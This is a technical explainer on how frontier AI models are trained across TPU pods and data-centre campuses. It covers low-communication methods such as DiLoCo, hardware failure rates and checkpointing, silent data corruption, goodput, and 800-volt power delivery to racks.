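Engineers usually split the model only within a pod and use data parallelism between pods. Each pod holds at least one complete copy of the model, and the pods average their gradients over the data-centre network once per step. This keeps the exchanges that occur in every layer on the fast direct links within each pod.

*Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of small open models, describes how Google trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 16 pods of 256 TPU v5e chips each. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, each split over 16 chips, so 256 copies trained in parallel.

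The averaging can happen in three stages. The chips in a pod first do a reduce-scatter over their direct links, which leaves each chip with a small piece of the pod's summed gradient. Each chip then exchanges only that piece with its counterparts in the other pods, and an all-gather inside each pod distributes the result. For Llama 3 70B, each of the 8,960 chips in a v5p pod sends about 31 megabytes to other pods. This takes 5 milliseconds, compared with 45 seconds for the full gradient.

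### When the network becomes the limit

The gigawatt run from the first section, in which 100 Ironwood pods train a model of 10 trillion parameters on 245 trillion tokens, is a harder test. How often the pods have to communicate depends on the batch size, the amount of text they process per step. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch, because beyond a critical size extra text barely improves the update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates from published experiments that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, reaching 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion. The same rule gives about 400 million tokens for a run on 245 trillion.

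A step then takes 6 × 10 trillion × 400 million = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 14 seconds at the cluster's useful speed of 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The gradient is 20 terabytes at 16 bits per number, and in an all-reduce each pod sends about twice that. An Ironwood pod can send 115 terabytes per second over the data-centre network (9,216 chips at 12.5 gigabytes per second), so the exchange takes 0.35 seconds, or 2.5% of the step. The chips can do part of the exchange during the backward pass.

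More generally, the exchange moves 4 bytes per parameter and the step takes 6 FLOP per parameter and token. In a dense model the number of parameters cancels out:

exchange time ÷ step time ≈ (2 × total FLOP/s) ÷ (3 × tokens per step × bytes per second per pod)

Making a dense model bigger therefore doesn't worsen the network bottleneck, but adding chips does, because the step gets shorter while the exchange takes as long as before. With the batch fixed at 400 million tokens, the exchange would take as long as the step if there were about 40 times as many pods. Mixture-of-experts models reach that point with fewer pods, because the pods must average the gradients of all the experts even though each token uses only a few. Epoch AI's example model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion per token, so its ratio of exchange time to step time is 18 times that of a dense model.

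If the 100 pods are split evenly between two campuses, each campus has to send 20 terabytes to the other in every step.

| Capacity between the campuses, each way | Time for one exchange | Compared with a 14-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits per second | 8.9 hours | about 2,300 times as long |
| 1 terabit per second | 160 seconds | 11 times as long |
| 11 terabits per second | 14 seconds | equal |
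| 400 terabits per second | 0.4 seconds | 3% |

Whether two campuses can train as one depends on how much fibre connects them. Distance matters little because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, which adds 5 milliseconds each way over 1,000 kilometres.

### Jupiter, Virgo and Pathways

Jupiter, Google's general-purpose data-centre network, connects machines to storage, ordinary servers and other sites. In April 2026 Google introduced a separate network, Virgo, for traffic between accelerators in different pods. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, explain that during training all the chips send at once in bursts shorter than a millisecond, and that one slow machine can hold up the whole cluster.

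Virgo has only two layers of switches. Chips connect to the lower layer, and the upper layer connects the lower switches to one another, so a message crosses at most three switches. Two layers are enough for so many chips because each switch has unusually many ports. The network is non-blocking, meaning the upper layer has enough capacity for half the chips to send to the other half at full speed. Google divides it into several parallel planes with separate control software, so a fault in one plane leaves the others working.

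One Virgo network can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or 14 pods, with 47 petabits per second between its two halves. That is about 350 gigabits per second per chip, 3.5 times what an Ironwood chip has outside its pod. A TPU 8t's direct links inside the pod are about 27 times as fast as its Virgo connection. At Virgo's speed, the exchange in the gigawatt example would take about 0.1 seconds instead of 0.35.

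Pathways is software that lets programmers treat many pods as one machine. A programmer writes the whole computation as a single program, usually with JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. Pathways then allocates the chips, starts each piece of work and moves data between pods. In the Gemma runs, one Python process controlled the entire job. Without such a controller, every host runs its own copy of the program, and programmers have to keep thousands of copies synchronised.

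At the launch of TPU 8t, Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that Google can use JAX and Pathways to scale to more than a million chips in a single training cluster. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) gives more specific figures of 134,000 chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Even at Ironwood's power per chip, a million chips would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, slightly more than the largest campus has today.

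Both statements describe capacity, not a completed run. Google gives no figure for the bandwidth between the sites and no measurements to support its promise of "near-linear" scaling. "Cluster" could also mean a pool of chips under one software system rather than a million chips updating one model in lockstep. The run Google has documented is much smaller. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes synchronous training on several v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. That means at least two pods, or 17,920 chips, though the real number may be far higher.

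### Runs across sites so far

Google had already trained its first Gemini models this way. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on TPU v4 superpods in multiple data centres, dividing the work in the same way. The sites synchronised at every step, and Google found its ordinary network fast enough for this. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* adds that each 4,096-chip superpod held one copy of the model.

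How much these runs prove depends on how far apart the sites were, which Google has not published. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unknown for the first Gemini, and Epoch AI describes the data centres in the Gemini 2.5 run as nearby buildings. Connecting neighbouring buildings takes far less new fibre than connecting distant campuses, but it does little to provide power from a different part of the grid.

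Nvidia has published a better test of distance. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, across two data centres that Epoch AI places 1,000 kilometres apart. Nvidia reports 49% utilisation across the two sites, against 51% at a single site, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds between them. It split the optimiser's state within each site and sent traffic between sites in chunks while the GPUs were still computing. Delay over such a distance is therefore manageable, at least for a model about a thirtieth the size of the one in the gigawatt example.

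Other developers have disclosed less. Lockwood notes that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5, and that an OpenAI paper on power stabilisation mentions jobs spanning multiple data centres on the same grid. Microsoft advertises 400 terabits per second for the wide-area network between its AI data centres, though this is presumably a total, so a single pair of sites may get less. Transformer quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

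Epoch AI estimated how widely a training run could be spread while still synchronising at every step. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. To average the gradients of its 72-trillion-parameter model, every link must carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Each exchange would then take 220 milliseconds in a step of about 5 seconds. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, which suggests that a company able to afford 10 gigawatts of chips could also afford to connect them. The design is only a calculation, however, and permits for fibre across many states could be harder to get than the money.

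### DiLoCo: communicating once in hundreds of steps

Developers without such links need a method that communicates less often. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best known. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023, drawing on federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model while their data stays where it is. DiLoCo has two nested loops:

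1. All sites start from the same parameters, θ.
2. In the inner loop, each site trains its own copy on its own text for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser and without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ. The difference, called the outer gradient, summarises what the site has learned in those H steps.
4. In the outer loop, the sites average their outer gradients, and a second optimiser uses the average to update θ. The next round starts from there.

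The second optimiser uses momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the current one. This works much better than simply averaging the sites' parameters.

Sites now communicate once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments reached 500 inner steps with a small loss in quality. In the two-campus example, 500 steps take nearly two hours. Sending 20 terabytes over that time requires about 23 gigabits per second, while synchronising at every step requires at least 11 terabits per second.

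That figure assumes an even flow of data, but the original DiLoCo sends everything at the end of the round. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times, in the background, while training continues. Epoch AI estimates that if the sites also compress each number to 4 bits, they need about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

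Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. A small program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to fragments from sites that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result.

In a test with eight groups of chips running at different speeds, waiting for all eight before merging fragments gave average scores of 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on vision benchmarks, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. Merging as soon as any one group was ready eliminated the idle time, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Giving the other groups a short grace period raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0, still with no idle time.

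*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that its training method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 in a simulation with eight data centres. In real training runs, models using the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

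### What it costs in quality

During the inner loop, the copies drift apart. The longer they train alone, the less their averaged change resembles the update that synchronised training would have made, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. Adding sites also lowers the model's quality. Citing experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend held, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site to reach the same quality.

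Douillard and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear loss with eight groups, in dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and in mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion per token. They merge the groups' changes in a new way, which may explain some of the improvement. But benchmark averages are also imprecise and could easily miss a modest loss of efficiency. In their tests of a 5-billion-parameter model, ordinary training averaged 70.1 on text benchmarks without hardware failures and 69.7 with heavy simulated failures, a larger gap than the 0.3 points between ordinary training and DiLoCo. For a company with only two or three large campuses, the loss is probably small either way.

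Other successors reduce communication further. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes, and *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) compares it with DiLoCo on models of 512 million parameters. *NoLoCo* (2025) synchronises small groups of sites instead of all sites together. In tests on models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, it converged up to 4% faster than DiLoCo.

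This evidence is weakest on scale. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, a November 2025 paper by Acker, Becker and colleagues, cited successful pre-training with up to 10 billion parameters. Since then, more than 70 independent contributors have used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. 0G, a company that promotes decentralised AI, cites a 107-billion-parameter run using a method called DiLoCoX, but concedes that it was a 4,000-step proof of concept on a simulated network.

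Google's 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. The experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips, and the millions of chips in the paper's headline result were simulated. Douillard and colleagues argue that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If so, it should work well for frontier runs, but nobody has published a test anywhere near that size.

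### Does a frontier run need several campuses?

SemiAnalysis argued that synchronous training at a single site was nearing its limits because of construction times, permits and power. It reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already preparing to train across campuses. Epoch AI disagreed in November 2025, expecting single-site training to remain the norm for about two years.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Training Grok 4 used about 100,000, so fivefold growth each year for two years would bring the largest run to 2.5 million by late 2027. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin was to have twice that, enough to hold the run at one site. Epoch AI called its conclusion far from certain, since companies might still spread their runs across many sites to use spare power.

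A year later, the margin looks smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, but the November 2026 ranking puts that date in the second quarter of 2028. In a June 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site was growing 3.3-fold a year, slower than the fivefold annual growth it assumes for training runs.

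On that assumption, a frontier run needs about 500,000 H100 equivalents today, roughly half the capacity projected for xAI's Colossus 2 campus in the June update. Around May 2027, a run would need more than the campus's full 1.1 million. In the same update, no site was projected to be much larger until the second half of 2027, and none was projected to exceed 2.5 million until November, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to reach 3.5 million. In September 2026, however, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would grow from 946 to 1,531 megawatts by February 2027. If its computing capacity grows in proportion, the campus could fit a run that follows the trend until about August 2027.

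A single campus may be enough for almost all of the two years, but only if construction stays on schedule and the owner uses nearly the whole site for one training run instead of serving users. Companies can train with fewer chips by running for longer, although that delays the model.

Google has more reason than most developers to link its sites. Epoch AI estimates that in June 2026 Google's largest tracked site had about 310,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 760,000 at Meta's largest, but that three Google sites around Columbus, Ohio, had over 500,000 combined. Epoch AI described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon at the time, and demonstrated only below the frontier. Developers publish little about their training runs, so outsiders could easily have missed a frontier run that spanned several campuses.

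The growth of reinforcement learning makes the question of how to train across sites less pressing, because distant sites can generate attempts at tasks with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. They need to receive new parameters occasionally and send back text, which is tiny compared with the parameters. A developer can therefore update the model on one campus and generate the attempts wherever it has power.

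## Keeping a training run going when hardware fails

The gigawatt example in the first section was based on 921,600 chips working for 100 days without stopping. In practice, parts of a machine this large fail many times a day. In synchronous training, each failure can hold up the whole run, because every chip needs the others' results before the next update. Vahdat told reporters at the launch of TPU 8t that "if any one chip fails, computation stops", according to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*.

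A slow part also holds up the other chips, and it is harder to notice than a failed one because it raises no error. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, or more than 4,000 slow steps at one step per second.

### How often something breaks

If chips fail independently at a constant rate, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to their number:

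time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

The best public figures for TPUs come from the v4 fleet. In *Resiliency at Scale*, Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024) report that in an average pod, 0.08% of machines (hosts with four chips each), 0.005% of link cables and 0.04% of optical switches failed each day. A pod has 1,024 machines and 48 switches, so it had a machine fail about every 29 hours and a switch about every seven weeks. At the v4 rate, a hundred Ironwood pods, with 230,400 hosts in total, would have a host fail every 7.8 minutes.

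Meta has published comparable figures for GPUs. Its Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table converts these rates to a common scale, assuming eight GPUs per server.

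| Source of the rate | Years of chip time per failure | Time between failures with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 fleet, machine failures only | 13.7 | 72 minutes |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 9.5 | 50 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 5.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 | 18 minutes |

The first row looks best partly because it counts the fewest kinds of interruption, while Meta's figures include software bugs, maintenance and network faults. Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs is also much worse than you would expect from its 32,000-GPU job. The larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may explain part of the difference.

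In the 32,000-GPU job, high-bandwidth memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions, and devices on the servers' internal connections caused another 18%. The GPUs' arithmetic circuits caused 7.4%, software bugs 7.1%, and cooling 0.3%.

### Finding and replacing the faulty part

On TPU v4, a small program on every machine monitors the chips and their links. Before each job, the system runs a short sample workload and compares physical measurements, such as link quality, with fixed limits. When a serious fault appears during training, the scheduler warns the job so it can save its state if there is time. The scheduler then restarts the job on healthy cubes, which the optical switches join into a new torus, and sends the broken machine for repair. Zu and colleagues report 99.98% availability for the system. That figure measures how often the hardware was ready for use, and a job can still lose much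 more than 0.02% of its time to restarts.

When a job hangs, every chip appears stuck, and engineers must find the one that the rest are waiting for. Meta's software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it reaches the source. If a job is merely slow, the software looks for the GPU that spends the least time in data exchanges, since the slowest GPU arrives last and never has to wait. Meta's engineers tested the software by causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

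Some faults can be fixed without replacing hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites records from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. For the rest, developers keep spares. Google kept a few cubes in each superpod on standby when it trained Gemini Ultra, according to *Gemini*.

Even with spares, a full restart takes longer on a larger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Loading the software and running the first step, which can take several minutes, brought the total to as much as 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 44% of the time for training. That share depends heavily on the estimated failure rate, and would rise to 80% with a failure every 50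 minutes.

### How often to save

A replacement machine loads the model's parameters, the optimiser's records and the position in the training text from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the run's state. The whole cluster then repeats the work done since that copy was made. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but interrupt training more often.

Suppose that saving pauses training for a time C, that the interval between saves is T, and that failures come on average M apart. Saving takes up a share C/T of the run. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes up T/2 out of every M, or T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

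best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

At this interval, the share of time lost is about √(2C/M). Restarting adds a loss that doesn't depend on the interval. For one TPU v4 pod, M is 29 hours, or about 105,500 seconds. If each save pauses training for 30 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 30 × 105,500) ≈ 2,500 seconds, or 42 minutes. The table applies the formula to larger runs and to a much shorter pause. Both pauses are assumptions, and the failure rates come from the measurements above.

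| Run | Time between failures | Best interval and loss, 30-second pause | Best interval and loss, 1-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TPU v4 pod | 29 hours | 42 minutes, 2.4% | 7.7 minutes, 0.4% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes, 7.3% | 2.5 minutes, 1.3% |
| 100 Ironwood pods at the v4 rate | 7.8 minutes | 2.8 minutes, 36% | 31 seconds, 6.5% |

The formula is reliable only when saving takes far less time than the gap between failures, so the 36% is rough. Still, a pause that hardly affects a run on one pod would severely slow a run on a hundred.

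Engineers shorten the pause with asynchronous checkpointing. The chips copy their state to the hosts' memory and resume training while the hosts write the copy to storage. Keeping copies in memory also speeds up recovery. Google Cloud says recovering from ordinary checkpoints can take up to 30 minutes on large clusters. Its multi-tier checkpointing keeps some copies in the cluster's memory, with duplicates on other machines, and sends others to slower cloud storage. On a job with 35,000 TPU v5p chips, this raised goodput by 6.59%.

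The best checkpoint interval also changes during a run as cluster conditions change. Google's *Boost Training Goodput* therefore recommends continuous checkpointing instead of a fixed interval. With a very short fixed interval, saves can come so often that they block training and leave the TPUs idle.

### Continuing with fewer chips

A run can avoid most of the restart if the healthy chips carry on without the broken ones. When a machine failed during Google's training of Gemini 2.5, the system dropped that machine's slice and continued with the others at about 97% of full speed until the slice recovered. According to *Gemini 2.5*, each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when the whole job waited for replacement machines.

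Hardware interrupted that run several times an hour. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remainder, or about two minutes per hour, went to dropping and restoring slices, and the other half went to rare cases in which this method failed. At 10 minutes each, four interruptions an hour would have taken 40 minutes.

Meta's method for 100,000 GPUs divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. If one group fails, the others keep training. Because the model changes at every step, the repaired group downloads the latest state from a healthy group while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the same summed gradient as the other groups and applies it to the same parameters, so its copy of the model matches theirs again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall per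 failure from 10 minutes to 3, which by Meta's estimate raises productive time from 44% to 80%. Tests on 256 GPUs showed no significant loss in model quality.

Decoupled DiLoCo, described in the previous section, goes further because its groups don't synchronise at every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 1.2 million chips and finds a goodput of 27% if every failure stops the whole job, 58% if the job drops the failed slice, and 88% with eight decoupled groups. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, far more often than in the fleets measured so far. At the TPU v4 failure rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 88,000 simulated ones. In the simulation, only dropping failed slices gives 88% goodput with 150,000 chips, so this simpler method may be good enough for a gigawatt site if new chips are as reliable as the v4 machines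 were.

### Wrong results without an alarm

Some defective chips keep running but return wrong numbers without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. One wrong number can enter the summed gradient and spread to every copy of the model. The damage is hard to predict. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm, and that the largest initial error isn't necessarily the most harmful.

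Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular input data. When the engineers repeated the computation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million tries. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment.

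The symptoms of these hardware faults look like software bugs. In one case, a GPU corrupted an intermediate result and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The model's prediction error jumped in several of them, at a different step each time, and the others ran normally. A bug in the code would usually have caused the jump at the same step in each run.

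Engineers make training deterministic so they can separate hardware faults from bugs. They fix the order of operations and the random choices, so that the same input gives the same output down to the last bit. ByteDance's system then gives two groups of GPUs identical text and compares short fingerprints of their results. If the fingerprints differ, it compares the results layer by layer to locate the faulty GPU. This cut diagnosis from days to under an hour, and determinism slowed training by no more than 0.01%.

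Google used a similar check for Gemini 2.5. The system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip, which usually exposed a faulty chip within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 steps overall. The true rate could be higher, since the system repeated only steps that already looked wrong.

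Ironwood has hardware that searches for errors without waiting for a suspicious step. Jouppi and colleagues describe a self-test built into the matrix unit and a circuit that repeats randomly chosen vector operations during idle moments and compares the results. The second check doesn't slow the chip down, and it has found defective chips that every other test missed. ByteDance's results support checking the vector unit, since in its GPUs, the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the matrix units.

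Silent corruption is rare on any one chip but common in large clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours. Google expected one every week or two when it trained the first Gemini.

### What a point of goodput is worth

Goodput measures the combined effect of all these losses, but companies count it differently. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of Google's TPU fleet first released in 2025, propose a stricter measure:

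ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once. Runtime goodput is the share of that time spent on progress that reaches a checkpoint, so work lost in a failure doesn't count. Program goodput compares the ideal running time at peak speed with the actual running time, so it is similar to utilisation. Wongpanich and colleagues designed the goodput measure because a chip can be busy without being productive, for example while it waits for data or repeats lost work. They report scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size.

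Published figures for single runs mostly correspond to the runtime part.

| Run | Chips | Productive time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | several TPU v4 pods | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several TPU v5p pods | 93% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 GPUs | 97% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | over 90% |
| Meta, later job | 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Google's target for TPU 8t | not stated | over 97% |

The Gemini 2.5 figure overstates productive time because about 4.5% of the steps computed were repeats or rollbacks, made while engineers fixed problems with the model. Excluding those steps lowers the figure to about 89%.

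Vahdat doesn't say what cluster size the 97% target for TPU 8t applies to, and the target is harder to meet on a larger cluster. At the v4 failure rate, an Ironwood pod would lose a machine every 13 hours, so even a 10-minute restart would take up only 1.3% of its time. A hundred pods would have a failure every 7.8 minutes. To stay at 97%, they could lose no more than 14 seconds per failure, including detection and repeated work. Gemini 2.5's training lost tens of seconds per failure, so reaching the target at that scale would require faster recovery or more reliable machines.

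On the 100-pod run, each percentage point of goodput is worth one pod, or about 10 megawatts of chips. A run that would take 100 days without interruptions takes 107.5 days at 93% goodput and 103.1 days at 97%. *Train AI for less* (Patil, 2025) puts the value of one point at more than a million dollars even on a much smaller job, with thousands of accelerators running for several weeks.

Multiplying utilisation by goodput gives the share of the chips' peak speed that a run actually uses. At 40% utilisation and 93% goodput, that share is 37%, which lowers the estimate for 100 days on a gigawatt to between 5.5 × 10²⁷ and 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This assumes that engineers measured utilisation only while the run was making progress. If they averaged it over the whole run, the figure already includes the stoppages, and multiplying by goodput would count them twice.

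High goodput can also hide slow training, because a chip that spends most of a step waiting for memory still counts as productive. At the 16% utilisation of the published DeepSeek-V3 recipe, raising utilisation by one percentage point would speed up training by 6%, compared with 4% from raising goodput from 93% to 97%.

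## Carrying power from the substation to the chip

A gigawatt campus receives electricity at hundreds of thousands of volts, while its chips run on less than one volt. The voltage comes down in five or six steps. Each step turns some of the electricity into heat and adds equipment that can fail.

Two formulas explain why engineers keep the voltage high for as long as they can:

current = power ÷ voltage

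heat lost in a wire = current² × resistance

Halving the voltage doubles the current, which quadruples the heat lost in the same wire. The table shows the current needed to carry one megawatt at each stage. The first and last voltages are typical values, and the alternating current (AC) figures are per wire of a three-wire supply.

| Stage | Voltage | Current per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage line | 345,000 V AC | 1.7 A |
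| Campus distribution | 34,500 V AC | 17 A |
| Inside the building | 480 V AC | 1,200 A |
| Inside the rack | 48 V DC | 21,000 A |
| At the chip | 0.8 V DC | 1,250,000 A |

### From the line to the rack

Transformers in the campus substation lower the voltage to about 35,000 volts, and cables carry the power to the buildings. At each building, more transformers lower the voltage to 415 or 480 volts. A transformer typically wastes only about 1% of the power. When one fails, everything it feeds loses power unless another can take over.

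Backup generators usually connect at this lower voltage. If the grid supply fails, a transfer switch connects the building to them, but they need several seconds or more to start. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) provide power until then. Because batteries store direct current (DC), the common type of UPS converts all the power to DC and back to AC, which wastes a few per cent of it even when the grid is working normally.

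In the standard design that NVIDIA describes, distribution units and busways (enclosed metal bars) then carry the power to the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to DC at 48 or 54 volts. *Re-Architecting Power Systems for AI Racks* (Bojja, 2025) gives targets for a new generation of these supplies, which Microsoft, Meta and Google designed together. The supplies should deliver more than 97% of the power they receive at full load, and their capacitors should keep a rack running for up to 20 milliseconds without input. That is long enough to switch between two feeds but far too short to start a generator.

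The losses multiply along the way. If five conversions each pass on 98% of the power, only about 90% reaches the chips.

Operators guard against failures with spare capacity. *800 VDC Architecture*, an Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes racks with four feeds, any three of which can carry the full load. This leaves a quarter of the capacity spare, compared with half if every feed had a duplicate. Nvidia also offers optional battery units that supply 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds. A training run can resume from a checkpoint after a power cut, so a hall used only for training needs less protection than one that serves users.

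The last conversion takes place on the tray, where the converter has to sit beside or beneath the chip. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes, and at that current even a few extra centimetres of copper would waste a noticeable amount of power.

### Why racks are moving to 800 volts

About ten years ago, Google promoted a change from 12 to 48 volts inside racks. According to StorageReview's *Inside Google's Plan to Deliver 1MW Racks and Cool Them Too*, this let the industry raise rack power from 10 kilowatts to 100. The next tenfold increase, to a megawatt, is impractical at 48 volts:

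1,000,000 watts ÷ 48 volts ≈ 21,000 amperes

1,000,000 watts ÷ 800 volts = 1,250 amperes

The current falls by a factor of 16.7, so the heat lost in the same conductor falls by 16.7², or about 280.

In practice, engineers use most of this gain to save copper. Bojja compares two busbars, the copper bars that distribute power inside a rack. One is 56 millimetres across and weighs 47 kilograms, while an 800-volt one is 14 millimetres across and weighs 3 kilograms. The thinner bar has a sixteenth of the cross-section and therefore 16 times the resistance, so the heat loss falls about 17-fold instead of 280-fold. Morroni, of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, estimates that a one-megawatt rack at 48 volts needs almost 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms) of copper.

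Google, Meta and Microsoft reach 800 volts by running one conductor 400 volts above ground and the other 400 volts below. This makes insulation easier because neither conductor is more than 400 volts from ground. The companies can also buy parts from electric-car suppliers, since electric cars already use these voltages.

The higher voltage comes with a change in layout. The Mt Diablo design moves the power supplies out of the computing rack into a separate rack beside it, called the sidecar. Adrian, Olariu and Sok (2024) estimate in *Mt Diablo* that this leaves room for up to 35% more accelerators in each computing rack. Operators can also add power supplies without redesigning the computing rack. The first sidecars, however, still deliver 48 volts.

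It is less clear when 48 volts stops being workable. Miller (2026), in *Tech Titans Outline Their Vision for 800 VDC*, reports that today's 54-volt racks begin to reach physical limits above 200 kilowatts. But in Huntington and Tu's roadmap, 54-volt power supplies 330 kilowatts in Nvidia's current racks and 570 kilowatts in the next generation, with liquid-cooled busbars. Supplying 570 kilowatts at that voltage takes more than 10,000 amperes, so the limit seems to be one of cost and space that engineers can raise for a while.

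Nvidia needs dense racks more urgently than Google does. It connects GPUs with short copper links, so it has to concentrate each linked group and its power draw in one place. Google's optical links let it spread a pod over many racks.

Sustained arcs are a safety problem with DC that AC largely avoids. When a connector comes loose under load, the current can jump the gap as an arc. Alternating current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps the arc go out, but direct current flows continuously. Nvidia's design therefore keeps each 800-volt cable dead until its connector is locked in place, and cuts the power before the lock can open. Faults elsewhere need fast breakers. Huntington and Tu note that conventional breakers can take up to 20 milliseconds to clear a fault, so racks need either a second feed or enough stored energy to last that long.

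### The shared designs are still drafts

The companies publish these designs through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware specifications. Microsoft and Meta announced Mt Diablo in 2024, and Google joined them. Diablo 400, the specification that Bojja cites, was at version 0.5.2 in May 2025.

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have since extended the work from the rack to the building. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* lists a joint white paper from March 2026, a specification for solid-state transformers from July, and more than 80 companies building compatible equipment. A solid-state transformer replaces a large transformer with fast electronic switches and a small transformer, and could convert the campus supply to 800 volts DC in one unit. Most current products accept only about 15,000 volts, but many large sites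 distribute power at 34,500 volts. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of products towards 2029.

Until then, operators can convert to 800 volts closer to the chips. Nvidia scheduled its 660-kilowatt power rack for production in the third quarter of 2026. A year later, it expects units of up to 2 megawatts, each feeding a cluster of racks. Ordinary AC distribution remains the default in Nvidia's designs. Amazon is not among the companies backing the 800-volt standard, as Patrizio (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers*.

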